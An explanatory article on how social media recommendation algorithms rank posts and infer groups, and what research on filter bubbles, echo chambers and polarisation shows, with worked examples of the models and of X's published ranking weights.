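# How recommendation algorithms connect people and narrow their communities

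## Personalised feeds, filter bubbles and polarisation: the background

A recommender system is software that predicts what a person will respond to and chooses what to show on that basis. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and suggest accounts to follow, products to buy on Amazon and films to watch on Netflix. They help someone with a rare illness or an obscure hobby find others who share it, wherever they live. Critics have long feared that people who can always find others like themselves may stop meeting anyone else, and that society may split into groups that neither know nor like one another.

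### What the software predicts

Social media platforms want advertising revenue and users who come back next month. These goals are little help in choosing which post to show a user first, because nobody can trace next month's visit to a single post. But platforms can measure engagement, meaning responses such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time, within moments of showing a post. Almost every social platform therefore ranks posts mainly by how likely the user is to engage with them, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

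In outline, the software gathers the posts it could show and estimates the chance that the user will like, comment on or share each one. It multiplies each chance by a weight set by the company, then ranks the posts by their totals. Suppose a like counts 1 and a comment counts 5. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.15. A post with a 4% chance of each scores 0.24 and ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it. Companies rank posts by different measures. According to Narayanan, YouTube ranked videos by expected clicks until 2012, then switched to expected viewing time after finding that ranking by clicks filled the site with misleading thumbnails.

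If feeds narrow what people see, this is a by-product of predicting their responses well, since the calculations are not designed to separate people.

### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

A chronological feed shows posts only from followed accounts, newest first, without predicting how users will respond. Facebook and Twitter offered roughly this in the 2000s. Reshare buttons then let posts spread from one circle of followers to the next. Twitter relied almost entirely on this system until 2016, when it introduced an algorithmic feed, which selects and orders posts for each user by predicted response. Ranking mattered even when feeds drew only on followed accounts. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so they were unlikely to see a post ranked near the bottom.

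TikTok reached the United States in 2018. Its main feed, the For You page, draws on all the videos on the app and depends little on whom the user knows. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's antitrust judgment in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The US government had accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of monopolising apps for keeping up with friends. Meta won, in large part because both apps had come to resemble TikTok. To compete with TikTok, Meta had added short videos called Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. Reels come from accounts the user does not follow, which Meta calls "unconnected content", and by January 2025 Americans spent most of their Instagram time watching them.

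The share of a feed that still comes from friends depends on what one counts. The oldest figure below is from Stepanov's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021), the newest is from Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), and the rest are from the judgment.

| What the figure counts (US users) | Date | Share from friends | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts seen in Facebook's main feed | 2021 | 57% (friends and family) | Stepanov |
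| Time spent on Facebook | January 2025 | 17% | U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia |
| Time spent on Instagram | January 2025 | 7% | U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia |
| Posts seen in Instagram's main feed | January 2025 | 5% | U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia |
| Views in Facebook's main feed | April–June 2026 | 20.2% | Meta |

These rows do not form a consistent series. Meta has changed its categories since 2021, and its 2026 figure leaves out advertisements and everything people view outside the main feed. Meta also counts a post that fits several categories as recommended content first, according to the companion guide to its *Widely Viewed Content Report*. The court's numbers came largely from Meta's own exhibits, and a low share for friends helped Meta's defence. Even so, the direction of change since 2021 is hard to doubt. In the spring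 of 2026, recommendations from unconnected sources made up 36.6% of views in Facebook's main feed, somewhat less than the 39.0% of the previous quarter but more than any other category. Meta still describes posts from friends and joined groups as "by far" the most common experience there, although the two together make up 34.8% of views in its own table.

Better prediction explains only part of the fall in friends' share of the feed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also pointed to faster mobile data, which made video watchable anywhere, and to outdated friend lists full of old classmates. Most importantly, people had stopped posting in public and kept up with friends in group chats instead. Instagram staff wrote that they were running out of friends' posts to show. The fall therefore doesn't prove that an algorithm displaced friends' posts, since some friends had already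 moved to private messages.

Feeds have become an ordinary way to get news. *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults get news from social media at least sometimes, up from 53% in 2020, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 adults in August 2026. Forty per cent regularly get news on Facebook and 34% on YouTube. TikTok's share rose from 3% to 20% over the same period. Yet only 1.1% of views in Facebook's main feed in spring 2026 were of posts with a link to an outside site. News on Facebook must therefore take up very little of the feed or come as posts and videos without outside links, and probably both.

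### From the global village to the filter bubble

In 1962 the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan wrote that electronic media were remaking the world as a "global village". He had in mind that villagers involve themselves in one another's lives and quarrel, and he later told an interviewer that the global village would guarantee disagreement. Readers have often taken the phrase as a promise of harmony.

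The opposite fear, that media would confirm what audiences already thought, is about as old. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, trace it to the 1950s and the communication researcher Joseph Klapper, who called mass communication an "agent of reinforcement". By the 1990s economists were modelling how easy contact might split a population into separate groups, and in 1995 the technologist Nicholas Negroponte predicted the "Daily Me", a newspaper in which the reader chooses every component in advance.

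Negroponte's forecast alarmed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose book *Republic.com* (2001) made "echo chamber" a common term for online life. Sunstein argued that general newspapers and broadcasters unintentionally give citizens some experience in common through "unplanned and unchosen encounters". Someone who opens the paper for the football scores, for example, passes a report about a strike or a famine, but a reader who chooses the paper's contents can exclude such reports. A reviewer objected in *Dangers Lie Beneath the Promise of the Internet* (Nieman Reports) that the most visited news sites were the online editions of general outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*, and that a personalised news service Sunstein had cited as a sign of the trend had already shut down.

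Sunstein took the argument further in a 2007 essay, which appears as the University of Chicago Law School's *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*. He wrote that readers no longer needed to build a Daily Me because companies could build one for them by collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar people have liked. He also gave three reasons why like-minded groups might drift towards extremes. Their members hear many more arguments for one side than for the other. They also shift towards the group's position to win its approval. Finally, people who are moderate because they are unsure of their view grow confident when everyone around them shares it.

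Sunstein did not think the drift was always bad. The antislavery and civil rights movements also grew out of like-minded groups, and such groups can develop positions that general debate would have suppressed. He worried that people would end up "both confident and wrong". Later writers who cite Sunstein tend to leave out this ambivalence.

In 2011 the activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser published *The Filter Bubble*. Search engines and social networks had begun to tailor their results to each user, and Pariser feared that they would create "a unique universe of information for each of us". Sunstein's typical reader chose the enclave, or at least much of it, but in Pariser's account a company's software decided what to display, for commercial reasons, and the user had no way of seeing what it had left out. Most of the debate since then has been about this difference.

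### What the words mean

*Homophily* is the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves, as when a keen runner makes friends with other runners. It occurs with or without computers, and the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton named it in 1954.

A *filter bubble* is a narrowed range of content that results from personalisation by an algorithm. For example, someone might watch a few videos praising one diet and soon find that their feed shows only videos like them. An *echo chamber* is a group whose members mostly hear views they already share, whatever the cause. A forum that expels everyone who disagrees is an echo chamber even if it lists posts by date. The Reuters Institute's literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* treats the filter bubble as a kind of echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the person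 inside it.

Polarisation comes in two main forms. *Opinion polarisation*, which political scientists also call ideological polarisation, is the distance between people's positions on issues. A country is polarised in this sense if about half its voters want to abolish a tax and nearly all the rest want to double it. *Affective polarisation* is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and how warmly they feel towards the other. A parent who would be dismayed to see their child marry a supporter of the rival party shows affective polarisation, even if both families want the same tax. Either form can change without the other, so evidence about one is not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

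Not everyone uses the words this way. Stray and colleagues collected definitions of "filter bubble" that range from Pariser's private universe to a group of people who prefer to talk among themselves, and researchers disagree at least as much about how to measure one. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don't Reflect Our Media Environment* recommends abandoning both metaphors, partly because they draw attention away from the benefits of easier connection. That may go too far, since the terms do little harm as long as writers distinguish the outcome from its cause.

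### Three claims that travel together

A sentence such as "filter bubbles are tearing the country apart" contains at least three claims:

1. People's exposure is narrow: most of what they see comes from, or agrees with, their own side.
2. Algorithms narrow it, compared with what people would otherwise see.
3. Narrow exposure divides society, by pushing opinions apart or by making people dislike one another.

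Each of these can be true while the others are false. Exposure can be narrow without an algorithm, as it was for a household in 1950 that read one party's newspaper and lived on a street where everybody else did too. An algorithm can also narrow a person's feed while they still see other views elsewhere. The Reuters Institute gives the example of someone who spends time in a very partisan community on Twitter but also comes across Sky News and the local paper on Facebook. A study that used only Twitter data would conclude that this person was in an echo chamber.

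Personalisation does not necessarily make a feed narrow, though the two are easily confused. Facebook has come close to giving each user what Pariser called a "unique universe". The 20 most viewed posts in the United States in spring 2026 accounted for about 0.03% of all views in the main feed, and Meta says it is uncommon for different people to see the same content there. But two feeds with no posts in common may still cover the same events and carry the same range of opinion.

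Narrow exposure might polarise the people who experience it even if it is rare, or it might be common and have little effect. Stray and colleagues complain that many studies show limits on what a recommender displays without testing whether those limits change what anyone thinks. A society can also divide for reasons that have little to do with feeds, such as the cues that party leaders give their supporters, or who lives near whom.

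The claims also need different evidence. To find out whether exposure is narrow, researchers have to track everything people read and watch. To isolate the algorithm's contribution, they have to compare the feed with an alternative, such as posts in chronological order, a random selection, or what users would have looked up themselves, and the result will depend on which alternative they choose. To test whether narrow exposure divides people, they have to change what people see and then measure their attitudes.

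The same distinctions matter to lawmakers. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Australia was consulting on whether to require platforms to offer a chronological feed. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, responded that engagement can fall by half on such a feed and that satisfaction drops sharply. His company has an obvious interest in the matter. But even if users liked the chronological feed, it would remove only the algorithm's contribution to narrowing what they see. Someone who follows only one party's supporters would still see only those supporters' posts.

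## How cheaper contact joins individuals and separates groups

People sorted themselves by shared interests long before recommendation algorithms existed. By 1929, when the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd published *Middletown*, their study of an American town, the car and the telephone had made distant acquaintances easy to reach. The Lynds reported that the young "go miles away, but fail to get well acquainted with those near by". Clubs were also becoming a common place to find friends. The business-class wives the Lynds interviewed had first met 26 of their 75 friends in clubs, compared with 6 of 71 for their mothers.

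Rosenblat and Mobius (2004), in *Getting Closer or Drifting Apart?*, cite the town as an early case of a general pattern in which cheaper contact joins individuals who live far apart but separates groups who live side by side. They built a mathematical model of the pattern, following an earlier model by the management scholars Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson. Neither model includes a recommendation algorithm. In both, cheaper contact has this effect as long as people have limited time and some preference for others like themselves.

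### Limited attention in a connected world

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997) pointed out in *Electronic Communities* that easier contact does not give people more time. Someone who can reach everyone must still choose whom to talk to. In May 1996, the search engine AltaVista had indexed more than 33 million articles and web pages, and reading a single month's additions would have taken over five years.

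Each person in the model has *access* to a certain number of others, and can keep up with only as many at once as they have *channels*. Everyone starts out knowing about one topic, which is their type, and learns about other topics from their contacts. A person's *knowledge profile* lists how much of each topic they can draw on, from their own knowledge and their contacts'.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson measure the similarity of two people by the cosine of the angle between their profiles. They multiply the profiles topic by topic, add up the products, and divide the sum by the lengths of both profiles. The result runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same mix of topics). Suppose a baker and a butcher each talk to one other baker, one other butcher and one brewer. Their profiles include their own knowledge, so the baker's is (2, 1, 1) and the butcher's is (1, 2, 1). The products add up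 to 5 and each profile has a length of √6, so their similarity is 5/6, or 0.83. If the baker then talks only to three other bakers and the butcher only to three other butchers, their profiles become (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and their similarity falls to 0.

The *index of balkanised affiliation* measures how little communities overlap. A person belongs to a topic's community if they can draw on knowledge of that topic. The overlap between two communities is the square of the number of people who belong to both, divided by the product of the communities' sizes. The index is 1 minus the average overlap across all pairs of communities. If two communities have four members each and share two, the index is 1 − 2²/(4 × 4) = 0.75. It is 0 when everyone belongs to every community and 1 when no two communities share a member.

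Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's main example has twelve people, four of each of three types.

| Situation of the twelve people | Average similarity | Index of balkanised affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.27 | 1 |
| Contact with near neighbours only | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Contact with everyone, no limit on attention | 1 | 0 |
| Access to everyone, limited attention, preference for own type | 0.27 | 1 |

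Without any contact, only the 18 of 66 pairs who share a type have anything in common, which gives the average of 0.27. If attention were unlimited, easier contact would lead from there to the global village in the third row. With limited attention and a preference for similar people, it leads from the mixed neighbourhoods of the second row to the separate communities of the fourth. Those communities score the same as twelve people with no contact. Their members know far more about their own topic than isolated people do, but no more about other topics.

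Nobody in the example dislikes the other types. The 2005 *Management Science* version of Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?* describes the process as a series of swaps. When two people of the same type come within reach of each other and both have room, each drops a contact of another type to make the match, which separates the groups a little more.

The preference need not be strong. In another example in the 1997 paper, everyone can reach everyone else but has only two channels. When people don't mind whom they meet, the index is 0.49. When they reserve one channel for their own type and leave the other to chance, it rises to 0.84, more than two thirds of the way to complete separation. Being able to pay attention to more people doesn't necessarily reduce separation. When Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson gave everyone 50% more channels and people used them to meet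 more of their own type, the index stayed at 1.

In the model, easier contact mixes groups if people want more variety than their surroundings offer, and separates them if they want less. A curious teenager in a village where everyone farms and votes the same way will probably meet more kinds of people online than in the village. A city dweller who lives among dozens of nationalities and trades but cares only about chess may meet fewer. Both cases must be common, and the model can't be used to tell which is more common.

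People who want varied contacts may also fail to get them. Suppose people differ in the quality of what they know and everyone wants the best-informed contacts. The best-informed people fill their channels with one another, so the next tier must settle for its own members, and so on down. Someone at the bottom who would happily talk to anyone finds that people in the upper tiers have no room for more contacts, although nobody set out to exclude them.

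Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson saw benefits as well as harms in separation. They cited a study in which oceanographers who used computer networks wrote more papers and knew more colleagues. But they noted that some discoveries depend on contact between fields. The theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, for example, came from a father and son who combined astrophysics with geology. Specialists deciding whom to talk to will usually ignore how a conversation with someone in another field might benefit everyone else, so there may be too few of these conversations even if each person chooses sensibly.

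Suggested accounts and groups make similar people even easier to find. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson already mentioned Firefly, a website that recommended music by collaborative filtering. In their model, such software speeds up the swaps, but people would make the same ones with a good enough directory. A rise in like-minded contact since the 1990s is therefore weak evidence that recommendation algorithms in particular are responsible.

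### Two kinds of separation

Rosenblat and Mobius asked what happens to individuals as their groups become more separate. They distinguished *group separation*, the share of all contact that is within groups, from *individual separation*, the average time news takes to travel between two randomly chosen people.

The model places people of two types alternately around a circle. In each period, a person starts four projects, such as a lunch, a conversation or a joint paper. Contact is free with the two next-door neighbours, who are of the other type, and with the two people just beyond them, who are of the same type. Contact with the next two people of the same type, four places away on either side, costs something. A project with someone of the other type always has the same value, while a project with someone of the same type is worth at least as much and sometimes a good deal more.

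Everyone therefore works with the two nearby people of their own type. They choose only whether to replace each next-door neighbour with a partner of their own type further away. If p is the chance that a distant partner is worth the cost of contact, then on average 2 + 2p of a person's four projects are with their own type, a share of (1 + p)/2. If cheaper contact raises p from 0.2 to 0.8, this share rises from 60% to 90%, and the share with the other group falls from 40% to 10%.

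News travels faster between individuals even though fewer conversations cross from one group to the other, because distant partners carry it further at each step. By Rosenblat and Mobius's formula, news advances in each direction by an average of (2 + 5p + p²)/(1 + p) places per period, which is about 2.5 places when p is 0.2 and 3.7 when it is 0.8. On a circle of 2,000 people, where two random people live 500 places apart on average, this increase in p cuts the time news takes to travel that distance from about 197 periods to 136.

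When the news reaches its destination, it may have to pass to a next-door neighbour of the other type. This takes 1/(1 − p) periods on average, so the wait grows from 1.25 periods to 5. In a large society the delay hardly matters, because the news has to cross between types only about once on a long journey. On a circle of 40 people, where the average journey takes three or four periods, the same delay can cancel the gain. Rosenblat and Mobius thought this explained why Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, who had simulated small networks, concluded that the two kinds of separation rise and fall together. If contact became free, p would reach 1 and news would never cross between types.

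Real social networks also contain shortcuts, such as a cousin abroad or a former colleague in another city. Rosenblat and Mobius added one random long-distance tie per person and found that individual separation still falls as contact gets easier, though by less. With shortcuts, an improvement that would halve the travel time on the plain circle divides it by only √2 (about 1.4).

Lower individual separation lets people hear sooner about jobs, inventions and anything else that travels by word of mouth. Greater group separation helps groups build their own institutions, such as political organisations and specialist academic journals, but it also preserves disagreement. In the model, people's preferences move towards those of the people they talk to, and the difference that remains between two groups equals the original difference multiplied by the within-group share of contact. Suppose the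 young want to spend 100 million on bicycle lanes and the old want to spend nothing. After talking, they end up 60 million apart if 60% of contact is within groups, and 90 million apart if 90% is. The larger gap makes it harder for the town to agree on a budget.

Two of the model's simplifications matter for social media. First, Rosenblat and Mobius assumed that types are perfectly mixed along the circle, although they acknowledged that people prefer to live near others like themselves. Cheaper contact separates groups less where neighbourhoods are already uniform, because there is less mixing to undo. Second, everyone has exactly four projects however cheap contact becomes, so each new like-minded partner displaces someone else. If cheap contact let people have 16 projects instead of four, a 10% share with the other type would be 1.6 projects, the same number as a 40% share of four. Group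 separation would have risen sharply even though nobody had fewer projects with the other type.

### Economists as a test case

Rosenblat and Mobius tested their predictions on fellow economists. American academics gained email, the web, and cheaper flights and phone calls in the 1980s and 1990s, and their joint papers record who worked with whom. Rosenblat and Mobius compared articles published in eight leading economics journals in 1980–1989 with those from 1990–1998. Two authors counted as distant if they worked more than 200 kilometres apart, and as similar if their earlier publications covered much the same fields.

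Among pairs of economists who both worked in the United States, a possible project with a distant partner was about 30% more likely to go ahead in the 1990s than in the 1980s, while one with a dissimilar partner was about 20% less likely. Economists seem to have worked less with nearby colleagues who studied other subjects and more with specialists in their own field at other universities.

The result on distance is firmer than the result on similarity, which in most versions of the calculation was significant only at the 10% level. Among pairs with one author abroad, however, similarity clearly mattered more in the 1990s, while Rosenblat and Mobius found no significant change in the effect of distance. They also had records only of papers that economists had published, not of projects that never happened. So to estimate how likely a project was to go ahead, they had to assume that the supply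 of possible partners of each kind had stayed the same, which they had no data to check.

Rosenblat and Mobius measured individual separation by counting the links in the chain of co-authors between two random economists. In networks built from 20 years of papers, the average chain shortened from 8.57 links in the period up to 1989 to 7.98 in the period up to 1999, a fall of 7%. In networks built from 15 years of papers, it fell by 16%. Economists were also writing more joint papers in the later period, which shortens chains by itself, and other researchers had argued that this explained most of the fall. Rosenblat and Mobius therefore deleted random links from the later networks until both periods had a similar number of links per author. Oddly, this made the average chain shorter, probably because it cut loosely attached authors out of the network. The falls of 7% and 16% include these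 deletions. Without them, the falls are 2% and 14%. Economists got closer by either measure, but the size of the change depends a good deal on the method.

### More friends, more polarisation?

Thurner, Hofer and Korbel (2025) try to link easier contact to politics in *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies*. They argue that once people have more than a critical number of close ties, a society must split abruptly into opposing camps.

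*A computational model explains the sudden rise in societal division* (Petrova, 2026) describes a simulation in which each person is for or against a series of political proposals. A tie between two people is friendly if they agree on most of the proposals and hostile if they disagree on most. The computer picks someone at random and reverses one of their opinions. The person keeps the new opinion if it brings them closer to their friends and further from their enemies, and otherwise usually goes back to the old one. When people have few ties, they form many small clusters with different mixtures of opinion. Above about five ties per person, the clusters merge into two large camps that disagree about everything and have only hostile ties between them. If 2% of the population are influencers who never change their minds, the split begins at about 4.5 ties per person but develops more gradually.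 It is also hard to undo, because the number of ties has to fall far below the original threshold before the camps dissolve.

In the two earlier models, groups grow apart because they meet less. In this model, people with more ties encounter more disagreement, and the strain turns some of those ties hostile. Thurner has also given an everyday explanation, that someone with two friends will put up with a lot to keep them, while someone with five can more easily do without one. The simulation differs slightly, because its ties can turn from friendly to hostile but never disappear.

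The evidence comes from two sets of surveys, summarised in *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (2025), an announcement by the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where the three work. In the first set, thirty surveys with more than 57,000 respondents in Europe and the United States, the average number of close friends rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024, with a sharp increase around 2008. In the second, the share of Americans with consistently liberal views rose from 14% in 1999 to 31% in 2017, and the share with consistently conservative views rose from 6% to 16%. The institute places the real threshold somewhere between three and four close friends, and notes that the change came as smartphones and social media were spreading.

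The timing fits, but it is weak support for the word "must". Each series rises only once, so anything else that changed around 2008, such as the financial crisis, would fit about as well. The friendship figures also combine two continents, while the figures on political views cover one country. However, the idea was not invented to fit these surveys, because *The effect of social balance on social fragmentation (2020)*, which simulated 400 people using similar rules, had already found that a small increase in the number of ties could tip a society into hostile groups.

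Critics have concentrated on whether people really have more close friends, as in Völker, Corten and Mollenhorst's *More social interactions, more polarization? The evidence is not there* (2026). Survey counts of close ties have been misleading before. In 2006 a widely reported article found that the share of Americans who named nobody with whom they discussed important matters had grown from about one in ten in 1985 to one in four in 2004. Claude Fischer disputed the finding in the same journal. The 2004 figures came from the General Social Survey, which Thurner and colleagues also used. If that survey undercounted close ties, a rise measured from it would be overstated. More recently, Lee, Lee and Hartmann surveyed 41,033 Americans between 2020 and 2022, when much contact had moved online, for *Transformation of social relationships in COVID-19 America*. They found that the number of people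 in respondents' closest circle stayed about the same, but political similarity increased among contacts who were not relatives. That is closer to what Rosenblat and Mobius would have predicted than to a threshold in the number of friends.

Górski, Vaccario and colleagues (2026), in *More connections, higher polarization*, share these doubts about close friendship but think that Thurner and colleagues may be right that more contact polarises. They suggest that the growth has been in weak ties, such as those with acquaintances and online followers. Strong ties put people under pressure to resolve tensions in groups of three, for instance when two of their friends hate each other. Rank matters more in weak ties, such as those between influencers and followers, an example Górski gave in an interview with the news service Science in Poland. In data on Spanish secondary schools, networks with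 a larger share of weak ties had more hierarchical relationships, and networks with more hierarchical relationships had more hostility. These are correlations among groups of pupils, and the rest of the argument relies on a simulation fitted to the same schools. Showing that weak ties had polarised a country would require data on adults over time.

Other simulations leave the question open because their outcomes depend on their rules. *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies* (Pham, Redner and colleagues, 2025) also finds that more connections bring more polarisation, but for a different reason: people's involvement in an issue affects how they form opinions about it. *Social polarization promoted by sparse higher-order interactions* (Pérez-Martínez, Lamata-Otín and colleagues, 2025) simulates people interacting in groups as well as in pairs. Group interactions increased polarisation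 where connections were sparse, because they limited people's exposure to dissent, and reduced it where everyone was connected to everyone else.

Perhaps the most useful evidence on political contact comes from *The Persistence of Cross Cutting Discussion in a Politicized Public Sphere* (Mutz, 2025), which compares two nearly identical surveys of Americans, taken before the elections of 1996 and 2020. In 2020, people discussed politics with more people, and with more who agreed with them, but conversations across political differences had persisted. We would expect this if people had added like-minded contacts without giving up the others, a possibility that Rosenblat and Mobius excluded by fixing the number of projects at four.

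## How recommenders and advertisers infer groups from behaviour

In the models of Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson and of Rosenblat and Mobius, everyone knows their own type and can recognise other people's. Recommender systems start without this information and work from logs, which record, for example, that one account watched a video for 40 seconds, another liked a post and a third hid it. From millions of these entries, software can calculate which users resemble one another, usually without anyone naming what they have in common.

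### From a log to a position

Engineers treat the log of users' behaviour as a table with a row for each user and a column for each video or post. Almost every cell is empty, because each user has seen only a tiny part of what is available. Collaborative filtering fills the empty cells with predictions based on other users' rows.

The simplest method dates from the early 1990s. To guess how a user will respond to an item, the software finds people whose past responses were similar to the user's and averages their responses to that item. It often calculates similarity with the same cosine measure that Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson applied to knowledge profiles. The method needs no information about the item itself. If fans of a crime series also tend to watch videos about restoring clocks, the software will suggest those videos to other fans of the series, even if nobody can explain the connection.

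This method fails when two users have no items in common, which is most of the time on a large platform. Matrix factorisation avoids the problem by giving every user and every item a position in the same space. It became popular during the Netflix Prize, a contest that ran from 2006 to 2009 and offered a million dollars for film predictions 10% better than the company's own. Koren, Bell and Volinsky set out the standard formula in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009):

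predicted response = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ

Here μ is the mean of all responses, bᵤ is how far this user's responses tend to be above or below that mean, and bᵢ is the same for the item. The last two symbols are vectors, or lists of numbers, one for the user and one for the item. The software computes their product by multiplying them position by position and adding the results.

Suppose four people rate videos out of 5, and the overall mean rating is 3. The software has fitted the user terms and vectors below to their past ratings. Other people have rated two videos that none of the four has seen. One is a long documentary about bread, with the vector (1, 1), and the other is a short football clip, with the vector (−1, −1). Both videos have an item term of 0.

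| User | User term | User vector | Prediction for the bread documentary | Prediction for the football clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 0 | (1, −0.5) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Chloe | 0 | (−1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Dev | −0.5 | (−1, −0.5) | 1 | 4 |

Ana's predicted rating for the documentary is 3 + 0.5 + 0 + (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 5. To find the terms and vectors, the software starts with random numbers, then repeatedly compares its predictions with known ratings and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the squared errors. A penalty on large values keeps a few ratings from having too much influence.

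We might call the first dimension "cooking or football" and the second "long or short", but the software has no such labels. Real systems use dozens or hundreds of dimensions, many of which don't match any idea we have a word for. Ana is close to Ben on the first dimension and to Chloe on the second, so the vectors don't divide people into fixed groups.

Without the product of the vectors, all four people would get the same recommendations. The user term raises or lowers all of Ana's predictions equally, so it never changes their order, and the item term is the same for everyone.

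### How X chooses posts

Running a large model on every post each time someone opens the app would take too much computation for any platform, so most first use a quick search, called retrieval, and rank only the posts it finds. X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its system for doing this than any other large social network. Its January 2026 release left researchers unimpressed, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). A much fuller release followed on 13 August, and Antipov (2026) reported its ranking weights in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

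Retrieval relies on embeddings, which represent similar things as nearby vectors. The user and item vectors of matrix factorisation are embeddings too. X (2026) describes two neural networks in the documentation for its May release. One turns a user's characteristics and engagement history into a vector, and the other turns each post into a vector. The software then retrieves the posts whose vectors have the largest dot product with the user's. Recent posts from followed accounts come from a separate store. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, a few thousand candidates enter the process and 35 posts reach the feed.

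To rank the candidates, a model adapted from the language model Grok-1 predicts about sixty responses to each post, from a like to a report. The code then scores each post by the usual weighted sum. These are some of the weights published in August:

| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
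| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Many users concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and the next day X added a note to the code to correct them. The weights apply to the probability that a particular viewer will respond in a given way, and reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a viewer will report a post lowers the post's score by about as much as a 47% chance of a like would raise it.

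Antipov writes that, according to the comments in X's code, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. If users who behave like Ana have muted an author, the model will predict that she would do the same, and the author's posts will rank lower in her feed. She has never met these users and cannot find out who they are.

A predicted response is not the same as approval, however. A reply counts ten times as much as a like, whether it is a compliment or an insult. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that found X's feed mistakes outrage for interest. A post from the other political side may therefore rise or fall in someone's feed depending on whether the model predicts that they will argue with the author or mute them.

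After computing the sum, the code adjusts the scores further. It multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep at least 25%. For original posts between people who follow each other, the weight on a reply rises from 5 to 20. A final step keeps the feed from repeating itself by favouring posts that differ from one another, which slightly lowers predicted engagement. However, posts on different subjects can still share a political outlook.

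X wrote in May that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, but people at the company still choose and change the weights. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like in 2023. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported a further change in October 2026, so the August figures may be out of date.

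### Building groups outright

Embeddings give people positions without dividing them into groups, but Twitter also built groups explicitly. Its engineers described the method in *SimClusters* (Satuluri, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The method starts with the record of who follows whom. X's *Communities Recommendations* explains that the system treats accounts that others follow as producers and accounts that follow others as consumers, and that one account can be both.

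Two producers count as similar if many of the same people follow them. If each has 100 followers and they share 40, their similarity is 40/√(100 × 100) = 0.4. The software links similar producers and looks for communities, which are clusters with many links inside and few to the outside. A consumer's interest in a community depends on how many of its producers they follow.

A recommender builds a new post's profile by adding the interests of each person who likes it. A post that physicists like will reach more physicists, and if a few opera lovers also like it, it will start to reach other opera lovers. A post can spread from one community to another this way, but only after some members of the second community have found it some other way.

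In the 2025 version that Bekavac and Mayer audited, SimClusters sorted about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities. The code does not show what any of these communities represents. Antipov reports that the August 2026 release still uses SimClusters to find posts from accounts a user does not follow.

In X's 2025 code, Grok also labels posts directly as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is "used only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the published code that ranks posts by it. But the code includes an option, off by default, to log how many posts of each kind a given viewer received. A platform doesn't need such a label to sort people politically, since follows and likes carry much of the same information.

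Since 2013, Facebook has let advertisers target lookalike audiences, which are groups of people who resemble their existing customers. A shop that sells climbing shoes, for example, uploads a list of its customers, and Facebook matches the list to accounts. Facebook then finds the people in a chosen country who most resemble those customers. The audience can range from the closest 1% of the country's population to the closest 10%. The shop doesn't learn who is in the audience or what they have in common with its customers.

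If an advertiser's customers are mostly young men, the lookalike audience built from them probably will be too. In 2019, after a settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook introduced a version of the tool for housing, job and credit adverts that did not use age, sex or postcode. Sapiezynski and colleagues found in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022) that these audiences were nearly as skewed by age and sex as ordinary lookalikes, because users' behaviour revealed the same information.

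### Adverts that find their own audience

An advertiser who targets everyone may still reach only some people. When a user opens Facebook, adverts compete for space in an automatic auction. Each advert's score depends partly on the advertiser's bid and partly on how likely Facebook thinks the user is to respond. If Facebook predicts that men are more likely than women to click an advert, it will win more of the auctions to be shown to men, even if the advertiser wanted to reach both equally.

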